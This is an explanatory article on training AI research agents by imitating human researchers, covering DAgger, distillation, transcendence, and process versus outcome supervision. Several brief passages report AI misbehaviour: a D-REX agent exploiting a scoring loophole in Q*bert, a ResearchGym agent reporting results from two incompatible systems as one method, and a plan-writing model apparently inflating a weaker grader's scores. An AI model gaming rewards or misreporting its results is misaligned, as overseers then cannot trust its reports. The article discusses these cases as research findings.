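|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
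| TravelPlanner (planning trips) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (using realistic websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The methods also reduced the need for demonstrations. On WebShop, an agent trained on an eighth of the demonstrations did better than one trained by behavior cloning on all of them, and on ALFWorld half were enough. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, predicting results raised the success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%. The trained models were a better starting point for reinforcement learning, which is one possible way to outperform the demonstrators.

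Explanations helped only when the agent had tried the alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues had the model justify the demonstrator's actions without seeing the outcomes of any other actions, success on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. This supports the suspicion that reasons invented after the fact can hurt performance.

But even explanations based on real outcomes could mislead a research agent. After dropout fails in the leaf project, the agent might try stronger dropout instead of inspecting the photographs, then write, "Stronger dropout leaves accuracy at 72%, so I'll look at the errors instead." In training, this text comes before the inspection, when nobody has yet tried stronger dropout. The imitator could learn to announce the results of experiments it hasn't run. This matters less in an online shop, because the price that rules out an item is usually already on the page. Training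 the model to predict results avoids the problem, because the model learns the outcome as something that follows the action.

The method also requires a way to return to the demonstrator's situation and try something else. A developer can often do this in computational research by restoring the code and data, but a biologist can't restore a cell culture to an earlier state. Trying three alternatives at each of the leaf project's five steps would add 15 experiments, which is practical if each takes ten minutes but not if each takes a week. Because the alternatives branch off from the demonstrator's path, the agent learns what happens one step away from that path, but not how to return to it after spending five steps on blur.

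### Having a stronger model grade every word

On-policy distillation gives the imitator feedback throughout its own work. The imitator attempts a task alone, then a stronger model, the teacher, calculates the probability it would have given each token in the attempt. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the imitator did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. If the imitator wrote "blurred" with probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the token's score is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, so training makes it less likely.

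Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish distillation from imitation by its use of the teacher's probability for each word it might have written. A human researcher can't be the teacher, because nobody can state these probabilities for their own writing, and the developers of many commercial models keep their models' probabilities private. A large open model trained on researchers' records could still teach a smaller one, but it would pass on its own errors along with the researchers' habits.

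Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, point out another weakness. A weak imitator's first attempts often go wrong early on, so the teacher ends up grading work that is already beyond saving. Their version of DAgger prevents this by having the teacher act on randomly chosen turns, with its share shrinking as training continues. At every turn, the teacher also gives the action it would have taken, and the imitator trains on those answers. This requires only the teacher's text, not its probabilities.

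The team compared the methods on long coding tasks, using two small Qwen3 models as imitators and a larger coding model as the teacher. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, out of the 466 in SWE-bench Verified that the team could run.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Behavior cloning | 22.9 | 23.4 |
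| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Teacher takes over partway | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger came first for both models, but its lead over on-policy distillation was only 17 or 18 problems, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison with reinforcement learning isn't fair, because that training used 293 tasks while the other methods used 2,338.

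Another result supports the explanation that DAgger reduces drift. Li and colleagues measured how far the smaller imitator's word choices were from the teacher's in situations the imitator had reached by itself. With behavior cloning, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then grew to 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. But behavior cloning had already taught this model to submit a fix in 98% of tasks, and DAgger didn't raise that figure. An AI judge attributed most of the remaining failures after DAgger to wrong solutions.

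Bug fixing is again an easier case than research, and the teacher there could also answer at every turn for very little money. The closest evidence from research tasks comes from Cai and colleagues, whose imitators improved after behavior cloning alone on runs by GPT-5, so compounding error didn't cancel its benefits. But the agents could submit several solutions and keep the best score, so mistakes made after a good submission didn't lower their result. On 185 of the 555 training tasks, GPT-5 itself improved on the starting code in some runs but not in others, so even the teacher sometimes went wrong on problems it could solve.

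## Can the imitator become better than the researchers it copies?

All these corrections pull a drifting imitator back towards what the demonstrator would have done, so at best it works as well as the demonstrator. A laboratory that wants discoveries its own researchers would have missed needs an imitator that performs better than every demonstrator in its data, which is called transcendence.

### Why a copy should be no better than the original

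Suppose three researchers contribute equally to the data and make good decisions 40%, 50% and 75% of the time. An imitator that has learned their habits perfectly behaves as if it picked one of the three at random before each decision. It therefore makes good decisions 55% of the time, less often than the best researcher does.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that this holds for any group of demonstrators. Write fᵢ for the policy of demonstrator i, k for the number of demonstrators, and R for the average reward a policy earns. With unlimited data, behavior cloning learns the average of the demonstrators' policies, and the reward of an average policy is the average of the rewards:

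R(imitator) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ the largest R(fᵢ)

The proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the example for any given situation, and that the imitator chooses actions with exactly the probabilities it learned. Developers can drop both assumptions.

### Predicting a researcher can be harder than being one

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues, against a common view, that a model trained to predict humans can become more capable than they are. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factorize, which is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires understanding both the problem and the person, even though making the mistake takes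 no skill.

The most important example for research in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists learned the results by running the experiment, but a model has to predict them before seeing them. A model that did this well would be able to predict results that the scientists didn't know when they chose the experiment.

Commenters on the post argued over how much this establishes. One objection was that the best possible score on a task is little guide to the score a particular system will reach. Defenders replied that the claim is only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, so nothing in the task itself stops a model at the human level. With a few hundred or a few thousand research trajectories, though, an imitator will probably run out of data while it could still get much better at prediction.

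Knowing more than the demonstrator also doesn't make the imitator act better. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays someone so accurately that she makes their mistakes, though she is less error-prone herself. If an imitator can tell that the researcher in the leaf project is about to blame blur for the errors, behavior cloning trains it to blame blur too. To benefit from the extra knowledge, a developer would have to use the model differently, for example by having it predict the results of ten possible experiments and then running the most promising one. The loss in the leaf example covers only the researcher's actions, so the developer would also have to train the model on the results.

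### Averaging out mistakes

A simpler way past the ceiling is to stop choosing actions with the learned probabilities. Language models have a setting for this called temperature, written τ. If the model gives action a the probability p(a), it chooses that action at temperature τ with probability

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all possible actions b. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the actions that were already most likely, and near 0 the model always takes the most likely one, which amounts to a vote among the demonstrators. The table shows how often the imitator makes the right choice after copying each of three invented groups of researchers.

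| What the researchers choose | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.25 | τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% choose well, the rest split evenly over four mistakes | 60% | 90% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 30% choose well, the rest split evenly over seven mistakes | 30% | 56% | 92% | 100% |
| 40% choose well, 60% share one bad habit | 40% | 31% | 16% | 0% |

In the second group, most researchers are wrong, but the vote still gives the right answer because their wrong answers differ. In the third group, the most common answer is a mistake, so the vote gives that wrong answer every time.

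Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion games for January to October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, without the rules or a picture of the board. To estimate each model's rating, the team had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

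At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to win roughly nine games out of ten, so the model trained on players rated up to 1000 was far better than anyone it had learned from. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded the rating cap on its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't clearly exceed its cap at any temperature.

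The improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the moves of the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. They suggest this is because a weak player may play reasonably for most of the game and then make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different positions, each blunder is unusual among the moves people play there, and a low temperature removes it.

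They think the third model failed because its demonstrators were too similar. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 varied their moves less than players rated up to 1000. A weak player behaves like a stronger player who makes random errors, but better players' errors may be more alike. If this also holds in research, averaging would help more with students as demonstrators than with leading scientists. Only one model failed, so this explanation is tentative.

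Research doesn't meet the conditions for averaging nearly as well as chess does, because researchers almost never face the same situation twice, as the leaf project showed. Averaging could still work, since most chess positions after about move 15 are also unique, and the chess models learned from similar games. But those models had an enormous number of games to learn from, while ResearchTrails has 599 trajectories.

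The assumption that researchers' errors are independent is probably the bigger problem. Researchers in a field read the same papers, attend the same conferences and train one another, so they pick up the same habits, such as the chemists' preference for popular ingredients and pH 8. A low temperature also suppresses unusual decisions, which include original ideas as well as blunders. In the leaf example, the imitator gave a probability of 0.10 to inspecting the photographs and 0.50 to stronger dropout. At a temperature of 0.5, it would inspect the photographs only about 3% of the time, and near 0 it almost never would.

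A research decision can also be worded in many ways, unlike a chess move, which has one standard notation. Suppose 60% of researchers would inspect the errors but describe this in six equally common ways, while the other 40% all write "Add dropout". The most likely text is then "Add dropout", although most researchers would inspect the errors. A developer can get around this by sampling many suggestions at a normal temperature, grouping those that mean the same thing and choosing the largest group.

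Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### Learning from specialists

The proof of the ceiling also assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to supply each example. In practice, a lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the imitator's resulting advantage "skill selection", and distinguish it from "skill denoising" (averaging out errors) and "skill generalization" (combining what different people know).

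Suppose researcher A makes good decisions in 90% of situations involving images and 30% of those involving text, while researcher B has the opposite strengths. Each averages 60% if both kinds of situation are equally common. If both supply half the examples of each kind, the imitator also makes good decisions 60% of the time. But if each supplies 80% of the examples in their own specialty, the imitator reaches 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% in both, which beats each researcher's 60% average even at a temperature of 1.

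For two demonstrators, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence of this kind requires

E[(r_A − r_B)(g_A − g_B)] > 0

Here r is how well a demonstrator does in a situation, g is the probability that the example of that situation comes from that demonstrator, and E is the average over the test situations. The condition holds when, on the whole, the better demonstrator in each situation also supplies more of the examples.

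The team tested all three mechanisms with simulated experts. They started from a large network of facts about people, places and organizations, replaced the names with fictional ones so that no model could already know the facts, and gave each expert correct beliefs about some facts and false beliefs about others. They then fine-tuned a language model on what the experts wrote.

In the denoising experiment, each expert made random mistakes. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but was only about as accurate as the experts at temperature 1.

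To test selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave experts different knowledge in each. An expert who knew a share s of an area wrote down a fact from it with probability αs + (1 − α), so at α = 1, experts wrote in proportion to what they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy fell as α decreased. They tested only values between 0.8 and 1, so the experiment covers only cases where experts write mostly about what they know. Even at 0.8, an expert who knows 90% of one area and 5% of another is nearly four times as likely to write down a fact from the first (0.92 against 0.24).

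Research often meets this condition because scientists work mainly in their own fields. An imitator trained on records from many fields could therefore be competent in more of them than any one person. But the condition can fail within a project. Biologists often do their own statistics, so most recorded statistical decisions in biology may come from non-specialists, and an imitator would learn to make those decisions as they do.

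Skill generalization is closer to what people hope for from a research agent, because no single expert knows the answer. One expert might know who founded a company, and another where that person was born, but neither knows where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each within a single expert's knowledge. They then tested it on combinations that required facts from different experts.

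| Method | Correct answers across experts |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple associations | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts also reworded in several ways | 37% |
| Model writes down the intermediate step | over 60% |

Writing down the intermediate step helped most because it splits a question that no expert could answer into two that some expert could. Research agents already write out their reasoning, so they can do the same. For example, one record might show that two cameras can render green differently, and another might show how to correct colors with a reference card. An imitator that combined them could solve a problem that neither researcher had solved.

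But in the experiment, the answer followed automatically from the two facts. In research, most combinations of known ideas don't work, and somebody has to find out which ones do. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery, which presumably includes inventing a genuinely new method.

### Giving better researchers more weight

If some demonstrators are better than others, a developer would like the imitator to learn mainly from the good ones, even without being told who they are. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called ILEED that needs only a label for who produced each trajectory. It assumes that demonstrators sometimes follow a good policy π* and otherwise choose at random among the N possible actions:

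πᵢ(a | h) = ρᵢ(h) π*(a | h) + (1 − ρᵢ(h)) / N

The number ρᵢ(h), between 0 and 1, is the expertise of demonstrator i in situation h. Training estimates the good policy and everyone's expertise together by finding the values that make the recorded actions most probable. If most demonstrators act similarly in a situation and one person's actions look random, the method assigns that person low expertise and gives their actions there little weight.

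In one experiment, a simulated agent had to unlock a door, cross a gap in a strip of lava and reach a green square. Each of three artificial demonstrators was an expert at one of these tasks. On the other two tasks, it took the expert's action only some of the time and otherwise acted at random. The scores are average rewards.

| Expert actions outside the specialty | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
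|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The imitator beat the best demonstrator only when the demonstrators were poor outside their specialties. When they were competent at everything, the imitator gained little from combining their strengths, and its own errors made it slightly worse than the best demonstrator.

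Beliaev and colleagues also trained ILEED on data from people. With demonstrations from six people of varying skill controlling a robot arm, it succeeded in 78.0% of trials, the same rate as a standard form of behavior cloning. It did better than behavior cloning when trained on subsets of the data, such as the demonstrations from the two worst operators (46.7% against 39.3%). In chess endgames, ILEED correctly ranked five groups of players by skill without being given their ratings. The team mainly used chess to test these estimates of expertise and didn't expect ILEED to play well.

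Commit histories usually record who made each change, so some research records have the label that ILEED requires. But the method needs enough decisions from each researcher to estimate their skill, and enough overlap between researchers to compare them. It also models mistakes as random actions, whereas researchers' mistakes usually have reasons and are often shared. If most of a field has the same bad habit, the method would probably treat the habit as the good policy and rate a researcher who avoids it as unskilled.

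### Learning what the demonstrator was trying to achieve

Another approach is to work out the goal behind the demonstrations and then pursue it more effectively than the demonstrator did. A person who drives slowly around a racing track still shows that the aim is to stay on the track and move forward. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, infer the goal by comparing good attempts with worse ones, which their method, D-REX, produces itself:

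1. Train an imitator by behavior cloning.
2. Let it act while replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
3. Assume that attempts with less randomness are better, and rank them accordingly.
4. Train a neural network to give higher scores to the higher-ranked attempts.
5. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores as high as possible.

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained agents. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The table gives six of them. The D-REX figures are for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

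| Task | Best demonstration | Behavior cloning | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |

Q*bert and Pong show what can go wrong. In Q*bert, the agent exploited a known loophole that allows nearly unlimited points. In Pong, it did far worse than simple behavior cloning.

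The idea has some appeal for research because replacing some of an imitator's decisions with random ones would almost certainly make its projects worse, and comparing the projects might show what good research involves. But each ranked attempt is a complete project, and the last step, reinforcement learning, needs far more of them. Brown and colleagues used 50 million frames for this step on each Atari game. The learned score might also reward the appearance of good research. For example, random decisions would probably produce fewer ablations, so an agent could learn to run ablations whether or not they answered a useful question.

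Their theory also requires the demonstrator to fall far enough short of the best possible performance, relative to the error in the learned score, for improvement to be guaranteed. Researchers probably fall far short of the best possible research, so the harder part of meeting this condition is learning an accurate score.

### Copying how a learner improves

The methods so far copy or combine what demonstrators can already do. Algorithm Distillation, introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), instead copies how a learner improves. The team ran a reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last competent ones. They then trained a model on these histories by behavior cloning, with the same loss as in the leaf example. The only difference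 is that the history now covers many attempts at the same task.

The later actions in a history are better than the earlier ones, so the model can't predict them well by copying what came before. It has to learn how the results of earlier attempts change what the learner does next. After training, the model improved from one attempt to the next on new tasks as its own history grew, without any change to its parameters.

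One of the tasks takes place in a dark room, a grid of 81 squares with a hidden goal. The agent knows only its own position, has 20 steps per attempt and gets a reward when it reaches the goal. A learning history includes the search for the goal, but a record of an expert who already knows the room does not, because the expert walks straight there. An imitator trained on such expert records might walk confidently to the wrong square, as in the leaf project without a technician.

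Laskin and colleagues tested this difference by training an otherwise identical model only on expert trajectories. In a game with ten levers that paid out at different rates, it did poorly compared with the model trained on learning histories. This was true both when the odd-numbered levers usually paid best, as in training, and when the even-numbered ones did.

This moves the ceiling without removing it. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, show that a perfectly trained model of this kind follows the policy

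π(a | h) = Σ_M P(M | h) P(a | h, M)

The model uses the history h to judge how likely each possible task M is, and then acts as the original algorithm would on that task. If the original algorithm learned poorly, the copy does too. The original algorithm did badly in a version of the dark room where the agent had to find a hidden key before a hidden door. The models that copied it scored below two methods that had extra information, such as the best action in each situation.

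Laskin and colleagues found that their model needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied. Leaving out parts of each history can speed up the learning, because the model then learns to improve in larger steps. But according to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), learning becomes unstable if the histories are too sparse.

Research logs resemble learning histories in that the researcher starts out ignorant, tries things, sees results and then makes better-informed decisions. In the leaf project, the move from dropout to inspecting the photographs is a small example of learning from a failure. This resemblance gives developers another reason to keep failures in the data, since a project with its dead ends removed looks like the record of an expert who knew the answer from the start.

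ResearchTrails is unsuitable for teaching a model how researchers improve their judgment because it leaves out the results that caused them to change course. The recordings in Scientist World are more suitable because they include the results, but they show AI agents learning, so a model trained on them would copy how those agents improve. To capture how human researchers improve, a developer would probably need records of the same people over many projects, and hardly any exist.

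Such records would also be very long. The history of a reinforcement learning algorithm can run to millions of steps, and ordinary language models need a lot of computation to process long histories. Ma and colleagues address this with a second model that repeatedly compresses older history into a short summary. They tested it on a lever game with an interruption of 50 meaningless steps in the middle. A standard model whose input held only recent steps lost what it had learned and started exploring again, while theirs continued where it had left off, even when they extended the interruption to 200 steps. A research agent whose log fills with installation errors faces a similar problem.

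### Using imitation as a starting point

The best-known system to surpass the people it imitated is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. DeepMind first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted their next move correctly 57% of the time. DeepMind then had the network play against versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to make it choose winning moves more often. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated humans. DeepMind combined the program with a search that looked many moves ahead, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

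DeepMind found that AlphaGo's search worked better when the imitator proposed the moves to examine than when the stronger, reinforcement-trained network did. This is probably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best one. The search could also choose moves that the imitator rated as unlikely. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a celebrated move after estimating the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000.

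AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. It began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day of training. A research agent that often matches researchers' next decisions might likewise do worse research than one that seldom does.

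Human examples turned out to be unnecessary for Go, but a computer can simulate a game of Go in moments and determine the winner exactly. If a research experiment takes ten minutes, one machine would need about 93 years to run 4.9 million of them, and there may be no agreed way to score the results. An agent that began with random edits to a program would almost never get a result worth rewarding. Starting from imitation is therefore much more valuable in research than in Go, although ordinary pretraining already provides part of that start.

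The mathematics program AlphaProof falls between the two. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, checking each with software. Reinforcement learning also improved on behavior cloning in research, both when Gong and colleagues rewarded agreement with researchers and when Lu and colleagues rewarded measured results. The gain Lu and colleagues found is what one would expect from AlphaGo, but their test was very small.

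Even without further training, an imitator can outperform the researchers it copies by making several attempts at a task. If it inspects the misclassified photographs 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The developer can then keep the attempt with the highest validation accuracy. This works for the leaf project because each attempt takes little compute and has a measurable result. Repeated attempts don't help with choosing a research question when nobody can tell which of 20 answers is best.

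### Would an imitator only repeat what people believe?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are the most prominent critics of relying on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people currently understand, so existing human data can't contain them. They also expect that human data good enough to improve a strong agent will soon run out, if it hasn't already.

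In Silver and Sutton's main example, an agent trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one trained on thinking from 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained on thinking from 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People moved beyond each of these ways of thinking by testing their ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton write that an agent that can't do this will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

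They apply the same argument to scores that people assign in advance. If an expert judges a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, an agent trained on that judgment can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They want rewards to come from an action's consequences, such as the measured strength of a new material.

This is a strong argument against training an agent on scientists' conclusions, but a weaker one against training it on how they work. Silver and Sutton describe scientific progress as making hypotheses, running experiments, observing the results and updating principles. A good research trajectory records these steps. An imitator of Newton's contemporaries would start with their beliefs, but if it had also learned to run experiments and take surprising results seriously, it could in principle abandon those beliefs, as people eventually did.

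The imitator would still tend to choose the hypotheses and experiments its demonstrators would have chosen. In the chemists' case, an agent that kept working at pH 8 could observe its results perfectly and still never learn what happens at pH 3. Experiments correct only the beliefs they test, so a developer may have to reward or require some experiments that researchers wouldn't have thought worthwhile.

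Silver and Sutton's alternative relies on measurable signals, which they expect to be plentiful. Their many examples include yields, error rates and energy consumption. These signals suit projects with a clear target, such as making a stronger material, but help less in choosing a new question.

### How to test for transcendence in research

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an imitator can develop better research judgment than all of its demonstrators. The small model that predicted journal tiers better than a panel of editors was scored on its agreement with the journals, so even a score of 100% would not show that its judgment was better than the journals'.

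A proper test would resemble the chess experiment. A developer could record researchers on one set of tasks and train an imitator only on those below some level of skill, such as the lower half. The developer would then give the imitator and the researchers the same new tasks, and see whether the imitator outperforms all the researchers it was trained on. Part of this is feasible, since RE-Bench already has scores from human experts.

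Current models can already do many short research tasks well, so an imitator might beat its demonstrators because of abilities its base model already had. The chess models avoided this problem because they learned everything from the games. A research test would therefore have to include the base model without the extra training, and preferably use one that does worse than the demonstrators. It would also have to run each agent at several temperatures, since the chess models exceeded their demonstrators only at low ones.

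Eight-hour tasks would show whether an imitator can become better than its demonstrators at improving a known score. Testing whether it can choose better questions would take much longer. The imitator and its demonstrators would each propose projects, and a separate team would carry them all out without knowing who had proposed which. If each side proposed 20 projects and each project took three months, the salaries and computing would cost about $3.1 million at the rates assumed earlier.

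## How does copying the process compare with rewarding the result?

A developer who must wait three months for each result, as in that test, has a good reason to train an agent on the steps of its work instead. This is called process supervision. It is the main alternative to an outcome reward, and behavior cloning is one form of it. A person can also supervise the process by approving or rejecting each step an agent proposes, without demonstrating the work.

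### The case for supervising the steps

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made an influential case for process supervision in *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a nonprofit that worked on AI tools for reasoning. They point out that people often trust a result because of how someone produced it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

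To build AI systems that people can trust, Ought proposes dividing a long task into short ones that each make sense separately, then collecting human demonstrations or feedback for each. To review the evidence on iron supplements, for example, the system clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks each study's relevance, design and risk of bias, discards those that fail, and summarizes the rest. A person can check any of these steps without knowing whether the final answer is right.

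Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer this approach for two main reasons. First, for many important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades, results are expensive or impossible to collect. A developer who can train only on results will therefore get systems that are good at short tasks, such as keeping people watching videos. Second, any score is an imperfect measure of what people want, and a capable enough system may raise it in ways nobody intended.

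They also concede that a system trained as a whole on its final result could almost always do better on any one metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced the structured systems those fields began with.

An agent trained on a person's approval can't discover strategies that the person underrates, an objection Silver and Sutton raise against scores that people assign in advance. Approval is still less restrictive than imitation, since a person can recognize a good idea they wouldn't have had. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the approach is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". The agent learns only from the approval of its current step, while the person approving it considers the long-term consequences, so the agent's plans can be only as farsighted as that person.

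Another objection is that people may approve steps that merely look right. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which ideas from language models often looked convincing to experts but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out. An agent rewarded for approval could learn to produce more ideas like these. Behavior cloning is less prone to this problem because it doesn't train the model to persuade anyone.

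### What imitation offers an overseer

An imitator takes steps that researchers recognize, so someone who has run similar projects can follow most of its log and notice when something is odd. Behavior cloning also gives the model no score to game during training. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes an agent that ran two incompatible versions of a system for matching images with text. Each version scored about 79% in one direction and 0.1% in the other, and the agent reported both high scores as the results of a single method. Rewarding the reported score would have made such behavior more likely.

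An agent trained to imitate researchers also learns their shortcuts. If the demonstrators tended to report the best of five runs, or to stop checking once a result looked good, the agent would pick up these habits as readily as the good ones. An overseer with the same habits probably wouldn't notice them.

An imitator might act like a careful researcher in 50 familiar projects and then do something strange when a new project's results are unlike anything in its training data. The overseer can read the imitator's steps but can't see why the network produced them. Stuhlmüller and Byun want a system in which people can understand the role of each component, and behavior cloning provides only part of that.

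### Rewarding plans with rubrics from papers

A developer can also reward a research plan before anyone carries it out. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, do this with checklists that a language model extracts from published papers. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads a paper and writes a research goal, a list of requirements for a good plan, and a reference solution. The goal describes the problem the researchers faced.
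2. Another model selects the best example from each paper and reduces its list to ten items, the rubric.
3. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal and writes eight plans.
4. A frozen copy of the original Qwen3-30B grades each plan against the rubric. It counts an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.
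5. Reinforcement learning makes the plans with above-average scores more likely.

The reward is the share of rubric items the plan satisfies, minus 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or in the wrong format. A plan that satisfies seven of the ten items earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. The grader is no more capable than the original model, but its task is easier because it can see the rubric.

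The team trained the model on 6,872 goals from machine learning papers. Then 25 experts compared its plans with the original model's plans for 100 new goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's plans. However, the trained model won only 36% of the comparisons on feasibility, because its plans were more complicated. The experts judged the plans by reading them, so the study doesn't show whether the plans lead to better research.

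The model may also have learned to exploit its grader. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from the scores given by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Goel and colleagues noticed that later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the weaker grader's scores, so they used the version of the model from step 100.

They also tried imitation, with poor results. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions reduced the share of rubric items that a smaller model satisfied from 12.0% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning with a grader of the same size raised it to 21.7%. The fine-tuned model copied the style of the reference solutions, even using the same first word, but began to miss requirements stated in the goal. This is weak evidence about imitating researchers, because the reference solutions were vague summaries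 of finished work written by a language model and satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items.

### Rewarding experiments that work

Si and colleagues run the experiments instead of using graders. Their system takes an idea in ordinary language, has a language model write the code, runs the code and returns the measured result. They used it to test ideas for shortening the training of a small language model and for improving the training of another model for mathematics.

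In each round of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-30B proposed 128 ideas for the first problem or 256 for the second, and the system tested them in parallel. Ideas that failed to run earned a reward of 0. On the mathematics problem, the average reward (accuracy after training) rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the score of the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement.

The ideas also became much less varied. In the first round on the other problem, 51 of the 128 ideas either replaced one type of normalization layer with another or averaged several saved copies of the model. By round 68, these two simple changes accounted for 119 of the 128 ideas.

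Si and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid complex ideas because their code failed more often. In an invented example, a complex idea runs successfully 40% of the time and then reaches an accuracy of 0.60, while a simple one runs 95% of the time and reaches 0.50. The average rewards are

complex: 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

simple: 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475

Reinforcement learning will therefore favor the simple idea. But a laboratory needs the complex idea to work only once, and if it made ten independent attempts, at least one would almost certainly run.

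Outcome rewards don't have to cause this collapse, since a developer could reward variety or unusually good results. Si and colleagues tried showing the model its earlier ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear early gains. An imitator that samples actions from the probabilities it has learned should keep more variety than a model trained on outcome rewards, though no more than its demonstrators had.

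Measured results were more useful when Si and colleagues used them to guide a search without changing the model's parameters. In each round, a leading model received earlier ideas with their results, then proposed both variations on the successful ones and entirely new ideas. The table shows the best result after ten rounds.

| | Mathematics accuracy | Time to train the small language model |
|---|---|---|
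| Starting method | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best method from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human method | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for mathematics came from a student in a university course, and the other human result came from a public competition in which people had built on each other's improvements. The difference between the two columns may therefore have more to do with the human competitors than with the search.

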